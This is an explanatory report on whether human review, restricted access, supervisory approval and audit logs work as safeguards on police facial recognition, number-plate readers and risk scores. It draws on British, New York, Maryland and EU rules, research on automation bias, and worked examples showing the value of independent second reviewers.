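# Human review, restricted access and audit as safeguards on police algorithms, and how well they work

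## How police tools produce matches, and what the safeguards are for

Police forces use software to pick out people and vehicles from collections of data too large to search by eye. Facial recognition compares a face with stored photographs. Number-plate readers check passing vehicles against a list of plates that police want to find, and risk-scoring programs use past records to estimate which people or places are most likely to be involved in crime. Any of these tools can lead an officer to the wrong person, and the officer running it can also use it to look into somebody's private life. Forces promise much the same safeguards against both problems: a person checks the result, only designated staff may use the tool, a supervisor reviews the work, and the system records every search.

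The value of those promises depends a good deal on the stage at which the person is involved and what they can see. Retrospective facial recognition, the search of a stored image after an event, has the most steps, and the British government has documented it in some detail. Every force in England and Wales runs such searches, according to the Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025).

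### From a still to an arrest

Suppose a doorbell camera films an assault. An investigator picks a frame that shows the attacker's face, called the probe image, and sends it to an operator, a colleague trained in the search software. The operator runs it against a gallery, the stored pictures of known people. The main British gallery is in the Police National Database, which forces across the country share. An official *Summary* (2025) of tests on the database's software says the gallery holds about 19 million photographs and is searched around 25,000 times a month. Officers took those photographs when they detained people, so a face in the gallery means only that police once held that person.

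Choosing the frame takes judgement, and American practice allows much more of it. Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law studied American police searches using some 20,000 documents obtained under freedom of information law. According to Security Management's *New Research Identifies Weaknesses in Policies, Procedures for U.S. Law Enforcement Use*, which summarises her account, officers may edit the probe before they search, by blurring the pixels of a poor picture or using 3D modelling to add features the camera didn't capture. Some American galleries consist of driver's licence photographs, so they can include people who have never had contact with the police.

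The software finds the face in the probe and converts it into a numerical template, which it compares with the templates in the gallery. Each comparison yields a similarity score, on a scale specific to the algorithm. POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, describes thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1, but a score of 0.9 on such a scale does not mean a 90% chance that two pictures show the same person. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), a test of software intended for a new national service, reports scores from 3,981 to 18,922 for pairs of pictures of the same person.

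The operator then sees a candidate list, ranked from the most similar face down. One setting caps the number of pictures on the list, and another, the threshold, sets the minimum score a picture needs to appear. Grother, who works on the US government's tests of face recognition software, illustrates the threshold's effect with a search whose eight best scores run from 3.142 to 0.016. The reviewer gets all eight faces if there is no threshold, but only one if it is set at 3.0. For retrospective searches, the British laboratory assumed lists of up to 200 faces, though it noted that lists in daily use may be shorter.

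The operator then compares the candidates with the probe by eye and decides whether any of them is the same person. This is the first point at which human review can stop an error, and it tends to matter most when the picture is bad. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2019), found that for at least 5% of images the software often ranked the right person first, but with scores too weak to separate true matches from false ones, so a person had to decide.

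If the operator sees a match, the investigator receives a name and, under the British procedure, looks at the pictures again. The name is an investigative lead, which may direct the inquiry but does not justify an arrest. An arrest requires corroboration, meaning evidence of identity that does not derive from the match, such as a fingerprint at the scene or phone records that place the person there.

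When a witness picks the suspect's photograph out of a line-up, that choice may not be independent evidence for the software's match. The software selected the photograph because the face resembles the one in the still, and a witness who saw the real attacker may choose it for the same reason. Argueta, Bowyer and Dhar (2026) found in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* that with larger galleries, witnesses were more likely to identify the wrong person and more confident in the wrong identification.

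It is unclear how much corroboration is enough, at least in the United States. Garvie found few if any policies or training materials that specified how much extra evidence an officer needs, how good it must be, or how independent of the search. According to Security Management, she also found that courts had not settled when a lead amounts to probable cause, the American legal standard for an arrest. In her cases, some officers had gathered separate and compelling evidence, while others had relied heavily or entirely on the search.

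### When the right person is not in the gallery

A face search ranks the photos in a gallery by their similarity to an image of the attacker. Some photo always ranks first, even if the police have never photographed the attacker. Without a minimum similarity score, the search then returns a list made up entirely of other people, and those at the top look like the attacker.

A threshold can empty the list of candidates, but it can also remove correct matches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured this trade-off for Cognitec, the algorithm used by the Police National Database. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who had a picture in a gallery of about 180,000, and 3,914 for people who did not.

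| Threshold | Person in the gallery: searches per 1,000 that found them | Person not in the gallery: searches per 1,000 that returned somebody |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 |

The right-hand column does not show the large differences between groups. At 0.80, searches for women who were not in the gallery returned a false match 9.9% of the time for Black women and 0.1% of the time for white women.

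An operator cannot tell whether the person sought is in the gallery, and the reliability of a candidate list depends on how often that is the case. For example, if 200 of the people sought in 1,000 searches are in the gallery, the software would find about 199 of them at the laboratory's rates and a threshold of 0.75. It would also return candidates in about 105 of the other 800 searches, so roughly one in three of the lists that reach an operator would contain only the wrong people. If 500 were in the gallery, that share would drop to about one in nine with the same software and threshold.

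Police do not publish the setting they use, and the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to disclose it, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The published hit rates suggest that it is 0.80 or lower. The official *Summary* puts the hit rate at the operational setting at over 99%, and in the laboratory's table the rate reaches 99% only at settings of 0.80 and below. False matches also start to appear in noticeable numbers in that range.

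Matching faces in street conditions is probably harder than the table suggests, because the laboratory used sharp, mostly well-posed photographs and the real gallery is about a hundred times larger. NIST explains that larger galleries tend to produce higher scores for the wrong people because they contain more people who look alike. Better software helps. The Idemia algorithm made no errors on the same pictures when the laboratory set the threshold between 3,052 and 3,981, but the test could not show whether any threshold would produce no errors on grainy CCTV images.

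Researchers have also looked for ways to warn the operator that the person sought may not be in the gallery. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) proposes a classifier to predict this from the ranks of the top candidate's other photographs, since galleries often hold several pictures of one person.

### Live cameras, officers' phones, number plates and risk scores

Live facial recognition starts with a watchlist, a gallery of faces that police draw up for the operation. A camera scans everyone who walks past, and software compares each face with the watchlist. When a score passes the threshold, officers nearby receive an alert with the two pictures, compare them and decide whether to approach. They have one candidate to judge and very little time, since the person is walking away. Unlike someone looking at a CCTV still, they can talk to the person before doing anything drastic.

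In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs the person in front of them with a phone and searches the image on the spot. For its tests, the National Physical Laboratory assumed that the phone shows up to six candidates. The picture is usually good, and the officer can take another if it isn't. A false match affects the person the officer has stopped, whereas in a retrospective search it affects somebody in the gallery, who may live at the other end of the country and not know about it until the police come to their door.

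Number-plate readers turn the image of a plate into characters and look them up on a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. After an alert, an officer can read the plate again and check whether the list entry is still current. Even a perfect reading identifies only the vehicle, not its driver. These systems also store sightings of vehicles that are on no list, so somebody with access can look up where a particular car has been.

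Risk scores differ from face and plate matches because there is no second image to compare with the first. The program combines items such as past arrests or reported crimes into a number or a rank, and an officer or analyst decides what to do about it. A reviewer can check whether the records are right, but not whether the person would have offended, so "wrong match" has a less exact meaning for risk scores than for faces and plates.

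### Two harms, four safeguards

One harm is over-reliance, where an officer accepts a false match in good faith and an innocent person is stopped or arrested. The cause may be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and look less hard for evidence against it. The other harm is deliberate misuse, where someone with a valid login looks up a former partner, a neighbour or a journalist for reasons unrelated to police work.

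Honest errors and deliberate misuse need separate treatment because better software makes honest mistakes rarer but makes a stalker's search more likely to succeed. POST also mentions a dispute over police searches of the passport database, which holds images of more than 45 million people. That dispute is about which galleries the police as an institution may search at all, and checks on individual officers do little to settle it.

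Human review, which requires a person to look at the output before anyone acts on it, is meant to catch wrong matches. It does almost nothing to prevent misuse, because the reviewer may be the person misusing the tool.

Restricting who can use a tool can improve the accuracy of matches or limit abuse, depending on how a force chooses the people. A training or licence requirement is supposed to produce better judges of faces. Confining access to a small unit leaves fewer people who could abuse the tool. A rule that reserves it for sworn officers is harder to classify, because their status makes them answerable to police discipline but doesn't show that they are skilled at comparing photographs.

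In supervisory review, a more senior officer approves a match before it goes further. This is mainly a second chance to catch an error. It helps prevent misuse only if the supervisor also asks why the search took place and the searcher cannot skip the review. An officer who wants a name for private use has no reason to submit the match for approval.

The audit log records who searched, when, for whom and for what stated reason. It is the main defence against misuse because it deters misuse and helps detect it, but both effects depend on somebody reading the log. It doesn't stop an honest mistake as it happens. A search that led to the wrong man's arrest can have an authorised user, a real case number and a lawful reason in its log. Investigators can use the log afterwards to reconstruct what happened.

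### What would count as working

The Home Office guide claims that a check by a trained officer makes police far less likely to arrest the wrong person. That may well be true, but the guide gives no figure, and the National Physical Laboratory did not test the operators' judgement. To support the claim, someone would have to show that officers act on fewer wrong matches with the check than without it.

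A low number of wrongful arrests does not show that human review works. POST reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were correct. Officers who approved every alert without looking would have been wrong ten times. If few mistaken arrests followed, that would be mostly because of the software, the threshold and the choice of watchlist. A better test of review is how many false matches reached a reviewer and how many of those the reviewer stopped. The test should also include how many correct matches the reviewer approved, because a reviewer who rejects everything will stop every false match but be of no use to an investigation.

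Access restrictions and audit logs work against misuse if staff make fewer improper searches than they would have made without them. This is harder to observe because people hide what they do. The number of officers caught can mislead, since it rises both when misuse spreads and when auditors start to look properly. A force would learn more by checking a random sample of searches against their case files, before and after tightening access, than by counting disciplinary cases.

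## What the rules require: who may search, who must review, what is logged

The rules for handling facial recognition matches vary widely from place to place. In New York, a possible match goes to a second investigator and then a supervisor, while British guidance allows one officer to decide how to respond to a live facial recognition alert.

### New York's central unit

At the New York Police Department (NYPD), only facial recognition investigators may run face searches. Under the NYPD's policy *Facial Recognition* (2026), revised in February, a detective who has a picture of an unknown suspect sends it to one of these investigators with a case or complaint number. The investigator confirms that the purpose is on a list of permitted ones, such as identifying a suspect, a witness or a missing person.

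The investigator may crop or rotate the probe image and correct its brightness, but may not alter the face. This rule is much stricter than the editing practices Garvie described elsewhere in the United States. The gallery holds only arrest and parole photographs, and a search outside it needs approval from three of the department's most senior officials.

The investigator then compares the candidates with the probe by eye, checking features such as ears, hairline and scars. Other facial recognition investigators review any promising candidate, and a supervisor must give final approval before the detective receives a report. The report includes a notice that the match alone does not justify an arrest or a warrant. The detective still has to establish probable cause with "other corroborating evidence".

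Under the rules, a wrong match has to get past at least three people before it reaches the detective. This gives more protection if they judge independently, but the NYPD does not require a peer reviewer to work without knowing what the first investigator concluded. It also sets no minimum for corroboration. The detective runs a "detailed background check" on the candidate, but any criminal record it finds does little to distinguish the attacker from a lookalike, because everyone in this gallery has an arrest or parole photograph.

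The department's rules for catching misuse are less exact. Officers must discuss each use of the tool, and the reason for it, with a supervisor. Supervisors must also inspect any area with police computers at least once a shift. Internal affairs, commanding officers and some others can ask the technology bureau to audit someone's computer activity, but the policy sets no deadline for auditing the searches.

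### Live alerts in Britain

The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the national guidance for police in England and Wales, calls the human check of a live alert "adjudication". Two people can take part. The operator, who runs the system, may be a police officer or civilian staff. The engagement officer, who must be a police officer, decides whether to approach the person, "supported, as needed" by the operator. The words "as needed" let the engagement officer decide without a second opinion.

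The College of Policing's main guidance requires a superintendent to authorise each deployment in writing, although an inspector can do so in an emergency. The superintendent considers the location, the watchlist and whether the operation is necessary. This review happens before any camera produces an alert, so it covers the operation and not individual matches, which a senior officer would hardly have time to check as people walk past.

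Forces turn the guidance into their own policies. The British Transport Police's *LFR Policy* (2026) says there "will always be a human being making the decision to engage". The Devon & Cornwall Police's *Overt Deployment of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), in force since July, makes a similar commitment. It also sets the threshold at 0.64 and allows up to one false alert for every 1,000 people who pass the camera, though the force expects far fewer.

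Devon and Cornwall also defines two false alert rates. The system rate covers all the false alerts the software generates, while the operational rate includes only those left after the operator has dismissed the ones that look wrong. The difference between them is the number of false alerts the operator stopped, which is very close to what a test of human review should measure.

Operators themselves decide which dismissed alerts count as false, so if an operator dismisses a correct alert, the wanted person walks on and nobody learns of the mistake. The force could check for this with its "Blue Watchlist", a list of police staff who walk past the camera so that the force can measure how often the software recognises them. It would only have to record what operators did with those alerts too.

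### Two American statutes

Washington and Maryland both require human review by law, but at different points in an investigation. Counsel Stack's *Washington § 43.386.030* (2026) requires "meaningful human review" of decisions that use facial recognition and have legal or "similarly significant effects" on people. An officer could argue that picking a name from a candidate list is not yet such a decision, because a lead has no legal effect until someone acts on it.

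The Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Procedure* (2024), an act in force since October 2024, requires a trained person to have "independently verified" a result before police use it for any purpose in a criminal investigation. The act does not define "independently". It could mean that the reviewer must be someone other than the searcher, or that the reviewer must not know the searcher's opinion. The second reading would better protect against the reviewer copying the searcher's mistake.

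The training requirement is also weaker than it looks. Authorised users must complete a state course every year, but the responsible department had until 30 June 2026 to develop it, 21 months after the act took effect. The act required the department to consider whether useful proficiency tests exist, but it doesn't require anyone to pass one. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Facial Recognition Model Policy* (2024) does specify that designated staff will have training in face comparison and annual bias training.

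Other parts of the Maryland act leave less to a reviewer's judgement. Police may use facial recognition to investigate only certain crimes, including violent crime, human trafficking and stalking, and may not use it on live video. The act also bars staff from using it to identify someone solely out of personal interest. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, says in *Nation's Strongest Regulations for Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) that these rules came from a compromise between police, industry and civil rights organisations after legislators had rejected a ban.

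The act's strongest wording concerns corroboration. A match cannot be the "sole basis" for probable cause, and police need "additional, independently obtained evidence", which the Maryland General Assembly describes as evidence "establishing probable cause or a positive identification". Under a strict reading, the other evidence would have to justify the arrest by itself, and the match would serve only as a lead.

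It is less clear whether a witness's choice from a line-up would be enough, since the software selected the suspect shown in it. But the act bars police from telling a witness beforehand that facial recognition picked out the suspect, which removes one source of suggestion.

### The European two-person check

The European Union's AI Act most explicitly requires a second reviewer. The requirement applies to remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance without their active involvement, for instance from CCTV. Under Article 14, nobody may act on an identification unless "at least two natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it.

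The explanatory text accompanying the rule, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, makes the rule easier to satisfy. The system's operator may be one of the two people, and it may be enough for the system to log their separate verifications automatically. Such a log can show that two people confirmed a match, and when, but not that the second one looked at the faces.

The two-person rule is weakest for agencies that can detain people, such as police and border guards. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it "disproportionate". The exemption requires a law that makes that judgement, but a national parliament can pass one to exempt its own police.

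Article 26(10), as reproduced by myctrl.tools, bars police from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect "based solely on the output" of a retrospective system. Article 5, as reproduced by Prighter, contains the equivalent rule for live systems.

The word "solely" is hard to apply when an analyst reviews a match and agrees with it, and an officer makes an arrest on that basis. A police lawyer could argue that the arrest rests on the analyst's judgement as well as on the software. A defence lawyer could reply that the analyst looked at the same two pictures the software had compared and added no new evidence. Maryland's wording favours the defence because it requires evidence from another source, not just another opinion. The European wording leaves more room for the police argument.

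The argument about retrospective searches is mostly about rules that do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the changes. The duty of human oversight for this class of high-risk system begins on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The ban on decisions based solely on a retrospective match is also among the postponed high-risk duties.

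### Status, training and unit

A force can restrict access to a tool by a person's status, training or place in the organisation, and these restrictions often overlap. The NYPD's investigators, for example, have a particular assignment and must complete training before they get access.

The British rules divide the work on live alerts by status, meaning whether someone is a sworn police officer or, more narrowly, in uniform. A civilian may operate the system, but only an officer may take the role that can lead to someone being stopped. This division follows from police powers more than from views about who is good at recognising faces. Maryland makes no such division, and its duties apply to a "police officer or other employee or agent".

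Under the Devon & Cornwall Police policy, a constable must be in uniform to make a person remove something that hides their identity, and an inspector or more senior officer must have authorised the power. This rule covers what an officer may compel a person to do in the street, not who may run the system or judge an alert.

A uniform has some value at that point, because the person being stopped can see that they are dealing with the police and can usually identify the officer if they want to complain. The person at the screen doesn't need a uniform for this, because the public can't see them. Sworn officers also answer to police discipline and may lose their career over misuse, but civilian staff can be accountable too. The NYPD threatens any employee who misuses facial recognition with administrative and possibly criminal penalties.

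Being a police officer does not make someone skilled at comparing faces. A constable with twenty years on patrol may have had no practice at deciding whether two similar strangers are the same person, while a civilian analyst may do it every day. If a restriction is meant to catch wrong matches, it makes little sense to exclude the analyst.

Training is more relevant, provided that the course teaches the task. The rules mostly require attendance, which is easy to record but is a poor guide to how well people perform afterwards. Licensing could be stricter if applicants had to pass a test with difficult pairs of faces and forces withdrew licences from people whose results got worse.

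Restricting access to a unit reduces the number of people with a login, and at the NYPD access ends when an officer moves to another assignment. It also separates the person who wants a name from the person who runs the search. A detective trying to identify a former partner's new boyfriend, for example, would have to give a colleague a case number and a permitted reason. The detective could still invent a story or use a real case number, but would have to deceive the colleague and would leave a request on file.

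### A phone in an officer's hand

Handheld apps remove this separation. In a British operator-initiated search, the same officer chooses the person, runs the search and acts on the result, so that officer's suspicion can influence every step.

The College of Policing guidance on live facial recognition and the Devon and Cornwall policy both expressly exclude these phone searches, on the grounds that an officer has chosen to submit a particular picture. The live rules requiring a superintendent's authorisation and a published register of deployments therefore do not apply to phone searches. This is odd if the concern is misuse, because a dishonest officer would need the freedom to choose a target.

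American immigration authorities have taken handheld searches much further. NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* describes a Department of Homeland Security privacy document about an app for local police who work on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal immigration police. Its users are probably officers in a programme that lets them make immigration arrests during their ordinary duties. Around 1,300 police agencies take part.

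The officer photographs someone's face, and the app compares it with more than 250 million government records, including visa records and a system for checking international air passengers. The officer then gets either an instruction to "not detain or arrest" or a reference code for obtaining more information from ICE. If the officer sees nothing else, they cannot compare the person's face with the matched photo, and any human check of the match would have to take place at ICE.

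Officers qualify to use the app by having the authority to make immigration arrests. That authority does not show that an officer is skilled at comparing faces, and the rule could give a great many patrol officers access. According to the document, the app launched in September 2025.

Garvie told NPR that she could not tell whether an officer needs grounds for stopping a person before using the app. If officers don't need grounds, they could photograph people in the street just to identify them. The department acknowledges in the document that these people could include US citizens, and it keeps every photograph for 15 years. It told NPR that its methods are constitutional but declined to give more detail about how officers use the app.

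The New York policy and the ICE app both leave the next step to a police officer, so both could be described as keeping a human in the loop. But in New York a specialist has to justify a match to colleagues before a detective is told about it, while a patrol officer using the ICE app may have to act on only a code on a screen while a person waits for an answer.

### Reports that software has drafted

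Some officers are now also supposed to check first drafts of their own police reports that generative AI has written. Mark43, which has more than 300 public safety agencies as customers, sells a tool that drafts reports from dispatch records and body camera footage.

The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* reports that California and Utah have passed laws requiring disclosure when a report involves AI, and that both states have added safeguards for accuracy and oversight. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*.

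Checking a draft should be easier in one respect than checking a face match, because the officer was usually at the scene and can compare the text with their memory. Someone reviewing a face match has normally never met either person in the pictures. Disclosure matters because a defence lawyer who knows that the wording may not be the officer's own can ask which parts the officer remembers and which they merely accepted.

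### What an outsider could check

A rule is easier to enforce if it leaves a record that someone outside the police force can obtain. American and British rules differ a good deal in this respect.

| Requirement | Record | Who outside the force can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland: annual report | Number of searches, types of crime, matches that led to further action, unauthorised uses | Anyone |
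| Maryland: annual audit | Audit results and the material behind them, kept for at least three years | The attorney general, public defender and prosecutors, on request |
| NYPD: review before a match reaches the detective | A match report in the case file, with the probe image and the warning notice | The prosecutor and, under disclosure rules, the defendant |
| Devon and Cornwall: review of live alerts | Number of alerts, engagements and arrests | Anyone, within 31 days |

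Maryland's rules are the easiest to check, because residents can see whether a police department has published its report. The Maryland General Assembly also gave people the right to sue a department to make it comply. The report's contents are harder to trust, because each department audits itself and can report only the unauthorised searches it has noticed.

Defendants in Maryland can learn more than the general public. Prosecutors must disclose which system and databases police used, and any results that led to further investigation. The disclosure might not include the rest of the candidate list. A defendant ranked second on that list would have good reason to ask who ranked first and why the reviewer ruled that person out.

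The New York record has a similar gap. The NYPD lists the probe image and the warning among the contents of a match report, but not the reviewers' names or any disagreement between them. A defence lawyer could confirm that the report included the warning but not learn from it whether the peer reviewer had doubts. The department's claim that it has never arrested anybody solely on a facial recognition result is even harder to test, because an outsider would need the evidence from every case and an agreed definition of corroboration.

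The most useful figures for live cameras would be the false alert rates before and after the operator's review. The Devon & Cornwall Police policy calls for staff to record and report both, but the list of what must go on the public website includes neither. The force deletes the biometric data from an alert within 24 hours of the end of a deployment, and most of the footage within 31 days. This protects the people who walked past, but the images needed to check the operator's decisions may be gone by the time the results are public.

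## Why a human check may catch errors or repeat them

All these rules depend on a person noticing when the software has returned somebody who only looks like the suspect. A reviewer who has information the software lacked could plausibly do this, but it is much less likely when the reviewer compares the same two pictures and already knows which face the software ranked first.

### What a person can add

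Suppose a search on the doorbell picture returns a very similar face, and the investigator then learns that the man was in hospital on the night of the assault. The software could not take this into account because it compares only faces, but the investigator can. The investigator can also refuse to pursue a match because the picture is too poor to judge.

Ben Green of the University of Michigan examines the wider appeal of this arrangement in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). Police officers, judges and social workers have to treat everyone alike while also responding to the circumstances of each case. Software is meant to provide consistency, with flexibility coming from the person who makes the final decision.

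One person's bias also affects fewer people than biased software does. Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, call the first "retail bias" and the second "wholesale bias". They imagine an official with a prejudice about eyebrows, who would handle about 3,000 cases a year. If 300 officials had to use software with the same prejudice, it could affect 900,000 people. Officials differ in their prejudices, so one may catch what another misses, but that advantage shrinks if they all follow the same software.

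A named reviewer can also answer for the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets the demanding condition that responsibility should trace back to someone who understood the system's behaviour and could influence it. Responsibility may also improve the check. According to *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on software that advises decision-makers, people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and take in more information.

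### Green's two objections

Green doubts that human oversight delivers these benefits. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines, manuals and court rulings on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven, including Washington's facial recognition law, call for "meaningful" human involvement.

Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies ask of them. A ban on solely automated decisions changes little, because most high-stakes tools already leave the final decision to a person and a token reviewer is enough to comply. Policies that require discretion or meaningful review demand more, but Green cites many studies in which people rejected good algorithmic advice and followed bad advice. He acknowledges an exception in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020),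 which found that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were able to override many of a risk tool's errors.

Green also draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". Agencies adopt software because it does a task better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than doing the task. If an officer struggles to tell two strangers apart in a blurred still image, having a computer propose one of them won't make the officer better at it.

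But a reviewer who is worse than the software on average can still catch some of its errors if the two make different mistakes. Much of Green's evidence also comes from risk scores, where the reviewer has to predict what somebody will do. Police who need to know whether the man in the doorbell video is the man in the gallery are asking about the past, and they can look for the answer outside the pictures. Green's evidence therefore applies more to an officer who glances at two photographs than to one who checks hospital records.

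The second objection, about legitimacy, is that officials who expect somebody to correct a tool may approve it when they would otherwise reject it. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because the score is useless unless it changes some sentences, and if it does, it has to be good enough to do so.

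Police rules that treat a match only as an investigative lead avoid this contradiction, but only if detectives collect corroborating evidence. Otherwise, Green's criticism applies in full.

### Automation bias and selective acceptance

Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. In the first, an officer follows a wrong answer despite evidence against it, such as a scar that appears in only one of two photos the system matched. In the second, an officer fails to act because the system gave no alert, for example by ignoring a wanted man who 

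walks past a live camera when the software misses him.

Difficult tasks and time pressure may make over-reliance worse, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes approval of every decision as the strongest form of human control, but warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. Green interprets the research as showing that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

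The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to be aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis from 2025, objects that this focus on suppliers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the police force decides how many alerts an operator must handle each hour.

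People also follow advice selectively, when it fits what they already believe. *Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested this on 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and for each they chose between two places to intercept the offenders. A mock AI system recommended one of the two. The researchers knew from earlier interviews which place officers would favour, such as the one near the motorway after a cash machine robbery.

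Officers trusted the recommendation more when it matched their professional instinct, and those who trusted it more were more likely to follow it. The difference in trust was modest, about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and even advice that conflicted with their instinct scored above the midpoint. The researchers' statement that officers "only trust" advice that confirms their views is therefore too strong. The study did not score the choices as right or wrong, and its analysis left out a group that received no advice, so it can't show how many errors officers would catch or how far the advice changed their decisions.

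Selective acceptance still matters for face searches because it affects which errors reviewers miss. A detective who already suspects a local burglar may quickly approve a match to that burglar, but would check a match to a retired teacher much more carefully. The review would then catch surprising errors but miss those that fit police suspicions, so people whom officers already suspect would get the least protection from it.

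Snow's interviews with public officials, reported in *From satisficing to artificing*, suggest that few simply deferred to algorithmic tools. They mostly combined the tools with their own judgement, and some ignored them. Interviews are weak evidence of how often people defer, though, because people may not notice that advice has influenced them.

Showing reviewers why the software gave its answer may not help them judge it. In the Dutch experiment, explanations made no statistically significant difference to trust. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested explanations of a predictive policing tool on retired police officers and members of the public. Combining text and visual explanations increased the retired officers' trust but did not lead to better decisions.

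### Who takes the blame

A reviewer also gives an organisation somebody to blame. Green describes how agencies can praise the software when things go well and blame its users when they don't. Austria's public employment service, for example, promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics pointed out its limits.

In Detroit, too, the three companies behind a facial recognition system blamed its users after police arrested an innocent Black man based on a false match. The police chief told the television programme *60 Minutes* that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and blamed a "horrible investigation". The force disciplined the detective and a commanding officer.

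Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they introduced a poorly tested system with known weaknesses on Black faces in a largely Black city. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Even if he was right that the investigation was bad, a manager who knows that a tool usually points to the wrong person also knows that any careless investigation could end in a wrongful arrest, and should plan for some carelessness.

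Accountability can make reviewers more careful if they have the time to check a result properly and the authority to reject it. A reviewer who has neither can be held to account for a mistake they could have done little to prevent.

### What an imperfect reviewer is worth

In an invented example, a police force runs 100 searches and takes the top candidate from each. Forty are the right person and 60 are not. A reviewer accepts 85% of the right candidates and 30% of the wrong ones, which leaves 34 right and 18 wrong. The review raises the share of correct leads from 40% to 65%, but 18 innocent people are still under suspicion and the force has lost six correct matches.

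A much worse reviewer might stop only 12 of the 60 wrong candidates and pass 38 of the 40 right ones. Even this check would spare 12 innocent people while losing two correct matches, and it would raise the share of correct leads from 40% to 44%. A force that already uses the software would probably be foolish to drop the check.

Buying the software because a person reviews every match would be equally foolish. The 48 remaining wrong leads come from the software, so human review addresses only a small part of the case against buying it. A fair comparison would also count the wrong leads that police get from other methods, including eyewitnesses.

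Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, criticises people who call for human oversight just because AI is unreliable, without asking whether a person would do better. The same reasoning limits what Green can conclude from human failings. They show that review is unreliable, but it can still be better than no review. Green partly accepts this, since he does not want governments to let algorithms decide alone.

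Green's point about legitimacy holds if the promise of review leads police to search more. A check that stops a fifth of wrong matches no longer benefits innocent people once searches rise by 25%. With the better reviewer, who stops 70%, searches would have to more than triple to cancel the benefit. Green gives examples of officials who defended a tool by pointing to human oversight, but he doesn't measure how much additional use resulted. His argument is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown.

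Review can also displace other safeguards. Under a 2025 White House policy, American agencies must assess the impact of an AI tool, train its users and offer appeals if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security has declined to classify several immigration enforcement tools this way, saying it does not fully rely on their outputs.

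Froude, an analyst at the campaign group Democracy Forward, replies that nobody can unsee an output. But an output can influence a decision without being a principal basis for it. Her example of surveillance towers on the border is more convincing. The towers alert agents when they detect a person, and since agents can't watch the whole border themselves, the alerts largely determine where agents go.

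Green proposes requiring agencies to justify a tool before they use it. They would have to publish a report showing that the tool suits the decision and that people can oversee it. Developers would test people and the software together in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use the tool. Agencies would keep monitoring the tool after adopting it. Regulators would presume that oversight didn't work until there was evidence that it did.

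The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology. Councils can make mistakes too, and Green admits that involving the public properly remains difficult. His demand for tests is easier to accept, partly because it doesn't depend on his wider political views. For example, he thinks governments should ban police facial recognition however accurate it becomes, and testing reviewers couldn't settle whether they should.

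### When a second reviewer helps

In the invented example, the force could send the 52 accepted candidates to a second reviewer with the same success rates as the first. How much this helps depends on how the second reviewer decides.

| Who has checked the candidates | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| One reviewer | 34 | 18 | 65% |
| Two reviewers, with independent errors | 28.9 | 5.4 | 84% |
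| Two reviewers; the second endorses half the candidates unseen and judges the rest independently | 31.5 | 11.7 | 73% |
| Two reviewers; the second endorses everything | 34 | 18 | 65% |

Here, two reviewers are independent if a mistake by the first doesn't make the second more likely to make the same one. An independent second reviewer rejects 70% of the wrong candidates that the first accepted, while one who merely endorses the first decision rejects none.

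The calculation is simpler with odds, the ratio of right candidates to wrong ones. The odds start at 40 to 60. Each independent review multiplies them by 85/30, or about 2.8, while an endorsement leaves them unchanged. For any further check, the multiplier is the share of right candidates it accepts divided by the share of wrong ones it accepts, counting only candidates that passed every earlier check. A further check therefore helps to the extent that its errors are independent of those of earlier checks.

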